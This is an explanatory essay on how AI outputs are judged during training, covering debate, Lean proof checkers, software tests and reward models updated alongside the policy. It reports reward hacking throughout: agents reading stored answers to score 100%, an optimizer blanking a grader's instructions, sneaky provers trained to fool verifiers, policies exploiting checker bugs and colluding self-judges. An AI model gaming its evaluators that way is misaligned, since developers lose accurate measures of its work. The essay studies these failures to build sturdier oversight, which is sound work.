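In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, so one model may point out a flaw in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with 507 human judgments across five experiments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

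Roughly half of the 16-point gain in accuracy from debate could come from participants losing confidence in wrong beliefs. They began below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for holding a mistaken belief about the topic. A debate that merely confused everyone would therefore have raised accuracy to about 50%.

Accuracy rose more when the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These two models had less room to improve than the human participants, but three small open models did not benefit from the debates.

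Other experiments with people found smaller effects. Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers two opposing analyses of each sentence, and their accuracy hardly changed. Recchia and colleagues had people read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Reading the arguments improved people's accuracy when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not overall.

In all these studies of critiques, evidence and debate, people judged answers that no policy had optimized against the assisted judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a judge assisted by a critic, but that judge was a language model. The closest evidence for human judges comes from *RLHS* (2025), which collects ratings after showing evaluators the simulated consequences of following the model's advice. In a study with human participants, the resulting policy served them better than one trained on immediate ratings.

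McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the proper test of critiques would be to train policies with and without them and compare the results, but they considered this too expensive. They also warn that critics might bias people's ratings in new, consistent ways that a policy could then learn to exploit.

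## Proof checkers and software tests: judges that never change

The people in these studies struggled to judge work that they could hardly have produced themselves. Mathematicians can give part of the judging to a proof checker, a program that verifies proofs it could never have found. The checker doesn't improve while a model trains against it, yet such training has worked well, which suggests that a judge doesn't always have to improve along with the model it judges.

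### How a checker verifies a proof

Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, is a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking.

Suppose someone wants to prove that 36 is even, and Lean's library already contains the theorem "if n is even, then n² is even". The proof applies this theorem to the number 6 and supplies a proof that 6 is even. The kernel then checks three things:

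1. The library theorem has a proof that the kernel has already accepted.
2. The supplied proof really does show that 6 is even.
3. The conclusion, "6² is even", matches the statement to be proved once 6² is worked out.

A proof that used 7 instead of 6 would fail at the second check. The policy, not the kernel, finds the number 6 and chooses a helpful theorem, and in a hard proof those choices take all the ingenuity. The kernel also requires every step, so how convincing an argument sounds doesn't affect the result.

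A proof checker therefore has a false-positive rate of almost zero and accepts almost every correct proof that the policy writes out in full. In the earlier acceptance-rate example, such a judge would accept 20% of the work in the persuasive style and 60% of the work in the careful style, so training would favour careful work.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which used Lean as its training reward. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. A second language model first translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs of these statements, and training reinforced the steps that led to proofs Lean accepted.

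At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reports a combined score of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's three included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Lean's kernel could not have solved any of these problems. The score alone doesn't show how much of AlphaProof's skill came from training against Lean and how much came from the original language model or the search.

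Translation errors do little harm in this kind of training. A mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement, so a proof of it is still valid. The policy practises on a problem nobody intended, but it doesn't learn to cheat.

Lean checks proofs but doesn't provide problems to solve, and a policy stops learning from a fixed set of problems once it can solve them all, as happened to the solver trained on a frozen model's search questions. Mathematics still has plenty of harder problems. According to engineer-news (2026), AlphaProof's successor solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, leaving 448 unproved.

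### The proofs of late 2026

Far stronger systems now submit proofs to Lean. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both came with Lean versions, and Anthropic's has roughly 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

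Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's kernel, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Lean served as a final check on these proofs. None of these accounts describes using it as a reward in training, so AlphaProof remains the direct evidence that a policy can learn from a frozen checker. The newer proofs show that Lean has remained useful as the systems whose proofs it checks have become much stronger.

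### Bugs in the checker

Proof checkers are software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, written with AI assistance, that a well-known conjecture about whole numbers is wrong. A recent version of nanoda, another proof checker, accepted it too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

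Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, points out that the false proof could pass both checkers only because of two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

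Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few such bugs for many years, then a burst of them in 2026, when AI models became good at looking. This gives the gap account some support, because stronger searchers found errors that were already there. But Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

Even a tiny error rate can matter on very hard problems. Suppose one in a million of a policy's attempts at an open problem is a valid proof, and another one in a million exploits a bug in the checker. Half of the proofs the checker accepts will then be false. If the policy can't find a valid proof, every accepted proof will be false, and training will reinforce only the exploit. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern with language-model judges, which their policy exploited only on hard problems.

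Besides issuing patches, Lean's developers introduced con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). This guarantee covers every possible proof, whereas KataGo's defences worked mainly against the kinds of attack it had trained on. The guarantee does not cover faults in the software that compiles and runs con-leche, so the developers also translated the checker into a second programming language. A fault is very unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

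Lean therefore did change as AI improved, though not during anyone's training run. Its developers fixed errors in it but did not make it better at finding proofs. This favours the judge account, because Lean had to become more accurate but did not have to keep up with the mathematical ability of the policies it checked.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may not be the statement intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

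That mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the Lean version accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the theorem would be true only because it applied to nothing. A policy that wrote its own statements and was rewarded for every accepted proof could learn to make such mistakes. The developer can prevent this by locking the statement before the policy starts.

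Mismatches are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code never states the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it did.

Checking a statement can be quick or very laborious. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined its wording. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof proved exactly that statement. By contrast, a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed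 to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it is meant to verify, because an AI translator can keep changing the argument until Lean accepts it. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is still true, but readers can't rely on the written argument. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. People or language models, which can be fooled, must therefore judge whether a translation is faithful.

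### Software tests

Programmers check most code with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests can stay as fixed as Lean, but they leave most inputs unchecked. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests try (2, 5) and (1, 3). A program that always returns the second number passes both. Lean would reject any attempted proof that this program is correct, because the proof would have to cover every pair.

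A policy can find errors of this kind without special skill. For example, training on two easy tests per problem did not make Wen and colleagues' programming policy more accurate.

An agent may also pass a test by finding the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that automatically rewrote AI agents' instructions to raise their scores, mainly on legal and commercial documents. In one case, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers that the developers had left within reach, though their true success rate was 68%. The test sets had at most 100 cases, so this result shows that a gap this large is possible, but not that it is typical.

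In another case, the system was adjusting a language model that rated software from 1 to 5, and it replaced the model's grading instructions with a meaningless placeholder. The model stopped giving ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the change as an improvement. The scoring program applied its fixed rule exactly as written, but the rule allowed the error to fall when the model gave no ratings at all.

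Tests can also reject work that is right. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. To build it, OpenAI had three experts review each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

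- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test would accept only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The audit focused on problems that the model found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it found flaws in 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 unaudited problems have none. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

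A test that demands an unstated name also rewards a model for remembering the published fix, and a model that only understands the fault will usually fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the release notes of a later version of the software, which described an option the task never mentioned. Training a model on such tests would teach it to remember published fixes.

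### Which work a checker can judge

Lean and a software test suite are both fixed, and neither could do the work it judges. They differ mainly in whether they make errors that the policy can find. An ordinary policy can easily write an incorrect program that passes incomplete tests, but a false proof that Lean accepts is extremely hard to find.

How far this kind of training can go depends on how much valuable work such a judge can check. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the same methods would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He worries that this includes improving AI.

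Many other tasks have no complete test. Wahi rejects any change that breaks fixed rules, even if the language-model judge approves it, but keeps the judge because no rule can determine whether a new instruction captures a general lesson or only fits one case.

Some software can be checked with proofs instead of tests. Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche and the proof that it is sound, with Breitner supervising closely. This was possible because logicians can say exactly what a proof checker must never do. Nobody can yet say as exactly what makes a contract protect a client or an essay explain its subject well, so the judges of that work will still make mistakes that a policy may learn to exploit.

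## Judges that are updated during training

When a proof checker can't judge the work, the games suggest updating the judge as the policy changes, much as AlphaStar's league kept adding opponents. An update can supply fresh data (examples of the current policy's work), adversarial examples (work made to fool the judge) or greater ability (such as a larger network or better-informed raters). An overseer of fixed strength can supply the first two but not greater ability, so it matters which of the three protects against overfitting.

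### Retraining a reward model between rounds

Developers who train on human feedback often retrain the reward model several times. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this practice over four rounds, each with four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human raters, picks the better answer in each pair.
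3. The researchers train a new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these choices.
4. They freeze it and optimize a policy with 410 million parameters against it.

The first round, ordinary training against a frozen reward model, is the baseline. The policy's gold score fell below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round the gold score stayed positive at that distance, even when the reward model had trained only on the newest comparisons. The number of comparisons, the size of the network and the gold model were the same as in the first round, so fresh data alone made the reward model harder to exploit.

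Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still. A sample of these comparisons, cut to the size of one round, was only slightly better than the newest data alone, so much of the extra gain came from having more data. The larger reward model also consistently beat the smaller one, so greater ability helped too. But the gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed slight overoptimization in the fourth.

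These results come from policies that started afresh in each round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better on average but couldn't fix policies that had badly overoptimized. These findings support the proposal in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint before retraining it with the current judge.

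The gold model is never wrong in this experiment, because its score defines the true reward. The results therefore don't show how well retraining works when an exploit fools the raters too.

### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the policy and the reward model together, using math problems with known answers. The reward model received the known answer along with each solution. In each training step, the policy first wrote 16 solutions to each problem and learned from the reward model's scores. The reward model then learned from two solutions to each problem, one that the policy wrote and a rule-based checker accepted, and a copy of it that a language model had altered to reach a wrong answer.

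The table compares this method with a frozen copy of the reward model and with using the checker itself as the reward. The figures are average accuracies on five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen policy, 1.5B | Llama policy, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

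(The paper's separate scores for the Qwen policy under the frozen reward model average only 29.2%, so the damage may have been worse than 38.9% suggests.)

Around step 120, the frozen reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1.0 while the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed. The updated reward model's scores stayed near 0.5. Updating hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test, which started at 89.4% and stayed around 89.7%, so the protection didn't come from greater general accuracy.

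Its actual source is less clear. The reward model never trained on the policy's own wrong answers, only on altered versions of its right ones. Hong and colleagues also didn't test a reward model that kept training on old examples, which would have shown whether the examples had to be fresh.

The practical gain was also small. Co-training made a flexible judge safe to use, but the rigid checker alone did almost as well as the full method. When the checker accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, but it misses 37% of correct solutions, often because of how they are formatted. The method needs the checker to supply its training pairs, so it can't be used as is for essays, which have neither a known answer nor a checker.

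### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a judge against deliberate deception. A large model, the *prover*, solves grade-school math problems, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train a verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. Half of the solutions are right and half are wrong, and the known answers serve as labels.
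2. They train the original prover again, with instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it.

The verifier starts from the same network in every round and trains for the same amount, so only its training examples change. The game therefore tests how much a judge can improve through retraining while staying small.

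The most effective reward was based on the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average. If this difference was positive, the prover's reward was the difference when the solution fitted its role and the negative of the difference when it didn't. Any solution with a below-average score earned −1. For example, a sneaky solution scoring 2 points above average would earn 2 if it was wrong and −2 if it was right.

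Another reward, which prioritized the role by giving a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit it, worked less well. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers solely to fool them, with three rewards and for up to 8,000 steps. They measured a verifier's size by its pretraining compute, as a fraction of the prover's.

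- At a hundredth of the prover's size, only the first verifier could be fooled. No attack succeeded against those from later rounds.
- At a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round, though they took longer as the rounds went on.
- At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers.
- At the prover's own size, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

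The last result fits poorly with the gap account, under which a judge as large as the policy should do best. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. The success at a hundredth of the size also has limits, because the verifiers learned from correct labels and 8,000 steps may be too few to find every weakness. One of the Go adversaries also succeeded only after a long stall.

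In another version, without roles, the prover maximized the verifier's score until its accuracy fell below 20%. The next verifier then trained on right and wrong solutions from that run, which is close to ordinary retraining on fresh data, but with perfect labels. The verifiers generally became harder to fool in the same way, but their resistance to the sneaky attacks improved only sometimes. Verifiers trained against sneaky provers became more resistant to all three attacks, so adversarial examples seem to add protection that fresh data doesn't.

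Some of the benefit carried over to people. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell when the prover had trained only to get right answers, because its solutions became hard to follow. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original prover's, and more of them were right. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a drop the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

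### When judge and policy share errors

Each of these designs had a source of truth outside the loop, either a gold model or known answers. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without such a source can settle on shared shortcuts. They conclude that such loops need human preference data or real competition between the judge and the policy.

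The risk is greatest when one network is both policy and judge. A policy with a separate judge can earn more reward only by changing its answers, but one that shares weights with its judge can also earn more by making the judge more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the result "always-yes collapse". In its experiment, training this way without protection lowered the score on an instruction-following test by about 19 points in 400 steps, to well below where it had started.

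Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, measured a slower version of this problem. Their system resembles the search game with a proposer and a solver. The proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and the solver trains on these pairs. The proposer's reward is highest when only one of the solver's five attempts matches the proposer's answer, and zero when all or none do. A much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, later checked the answers against the documents but did not affect training.

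Between the first and third rounds, the share of comparisons in which both sides gave the same wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Agreement within the loop also rose, which looked like progress.

| Method | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Search benchmarks, 4B | Search benchmarks, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
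| Standard training | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| The same model rechecks each question | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| Solvers score only documents they haven't trained on | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Rechecking by having the model answer each question six more times barely helped, because all six answers could share an error. It worked better to split the documents into two groups and train an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scored only questions from the other group, so it could not reward an error it had learned from the same document. An extra solver trained on the same documents as the questions gave almost no protection, with false agreement of 6.4% and 8.7%, so a second judge helps little if it learned from the same mistakes.

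### Collapse without a check on the questions

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, asked what keeps this kind of self-play stable. One language model with 4 billion parameters both wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. The researchers varied three things:

- The solver's reward was either *grounded*, for matching the program's real output, or *ungrounded*, for agreeing with its other attempts. If all 16 attempts gave the same answer, each earned the full ungrounded reward, whether the answer was right or wrong.
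- The proposer earned more when the solver failed. The system judged failure against either the real output (grounded) or the output that the proposer had claimed (ungrounded).
- A *gate* could admit only programs that ran successfully and printed the same thing twice. With the gate off, almost anything went into the training set.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return one definite integer. Before training, the model answered correctly about 14% of the time in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

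| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.7% | 18% |

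An ungrounded reward did little harm while the gate was on. Without the gate, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and within about 200 steps it earned nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. In Python, even a grounded reward failed without the gate, because the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs. The artificial language doesn't allow such programs, so only the solvers with ungrounded rewards collapsed there.

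Grounding the proposer's reward in the truth even made the Python runs collapse sooner when the gate was off and the solver was ungrounded. Pu and colleagues think this is because a grounded proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily.

The gate is itself a frozen judge, but it judges questions instead of answers. It needs to be strict. With both rewards ungrounded, when the gate let through 5% of faulty programs, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs hardly changed. The model still scored 65% on that test when the gate let through 20% of faulty programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. Even at 40%, the average score on a broader set of tests stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

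### Changing rubrics and pools of judges

For open-ended work, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model mark which ones an answer meets. An easy way to vary such a judge is to ignore some of the criteria at random. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made a new random selection at every training step. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

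| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The gains held under the outside judge, but they came from a slower decline rather than much better answers at the peak. On the science questions, the policy trained on full rubrics fell 21.5 points from its best score, and the policies trained with dropout still fell 16 to 18. This is consistent with the rock-paper-scissors example, in which the opponent's favourite gesture kept changing. Variation makes a single trick less reliable, but a policy can learn tricks that satisfy most of the criteria at once. Near-duplicate criteria make this easier, because if two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together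 improved Sonnet's scores further.

Random selection also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that even a stronger judge didn't prevent exploitation when the rubric left out important kinds of failure. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* by adding criteria during training, based on comparisons between the current policy's answers and those of a reference policy. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on a range of tests, including GPQA, a set of science questions with known answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts, and a developer could combine it with either method.

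Pools of judges have done worse when their members were frozen. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a policy earned reward only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted its answer. During training, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy stayed the same. A larger Qwen judge outside the pool accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% afterwards.

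A strict pool of judges blocks exploits that work on only one member, so training favours exploits that work on all of them, which are also the most likely to fool a judge outside the pool. According to the study, this is because all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, adding more judges of the same kind won't help much, but adding one that solves the problem before judging the answer may help.

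### What updating costs

Retraining on human feedback needs new labels in every round. Wolf and colleagues got their labels from a gold model, and their best results came from training on a collection that grew each round. A developer would have to pay people to label each batch. Kirchner and colleagues needed a known answer to every problem, which limits their method to work that someone can already check.

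Updating can also make training less stable, even after a good start. Pu and colleagues kept their gate strict for 150 steps, then began admitting 5% of faulty programs. Until step 400, this run kept pace with one whose gate stayed strict, but by step 500 its accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate. Learning eventually stalled under the strict gate too, because the proposer ran out of useful new programs, but Pu and colleagues found no sign that a looser gate would have helped.

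The developer also loses a constant measure of progress, because scores from different versions of the judge aren't comparable. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the policy with rewards near 0.5 was improving, while the one with rewards near 1.0 had collapsed. The 50% win rate between Singh's two learning networks was uninformative for the same reason.

A developer who updates the judge therefore needs a second measure that stays fixed and never provides the reward. Yang and colleagues used Sonnet for this, but it cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford to run it only at intervals. A fixed measure can also fail. The larger Qwen judge was not used in training against the pool, yet it accepted far more wrong answers by the end, and a developer who relied on it would have mistaken this for steady improvement.
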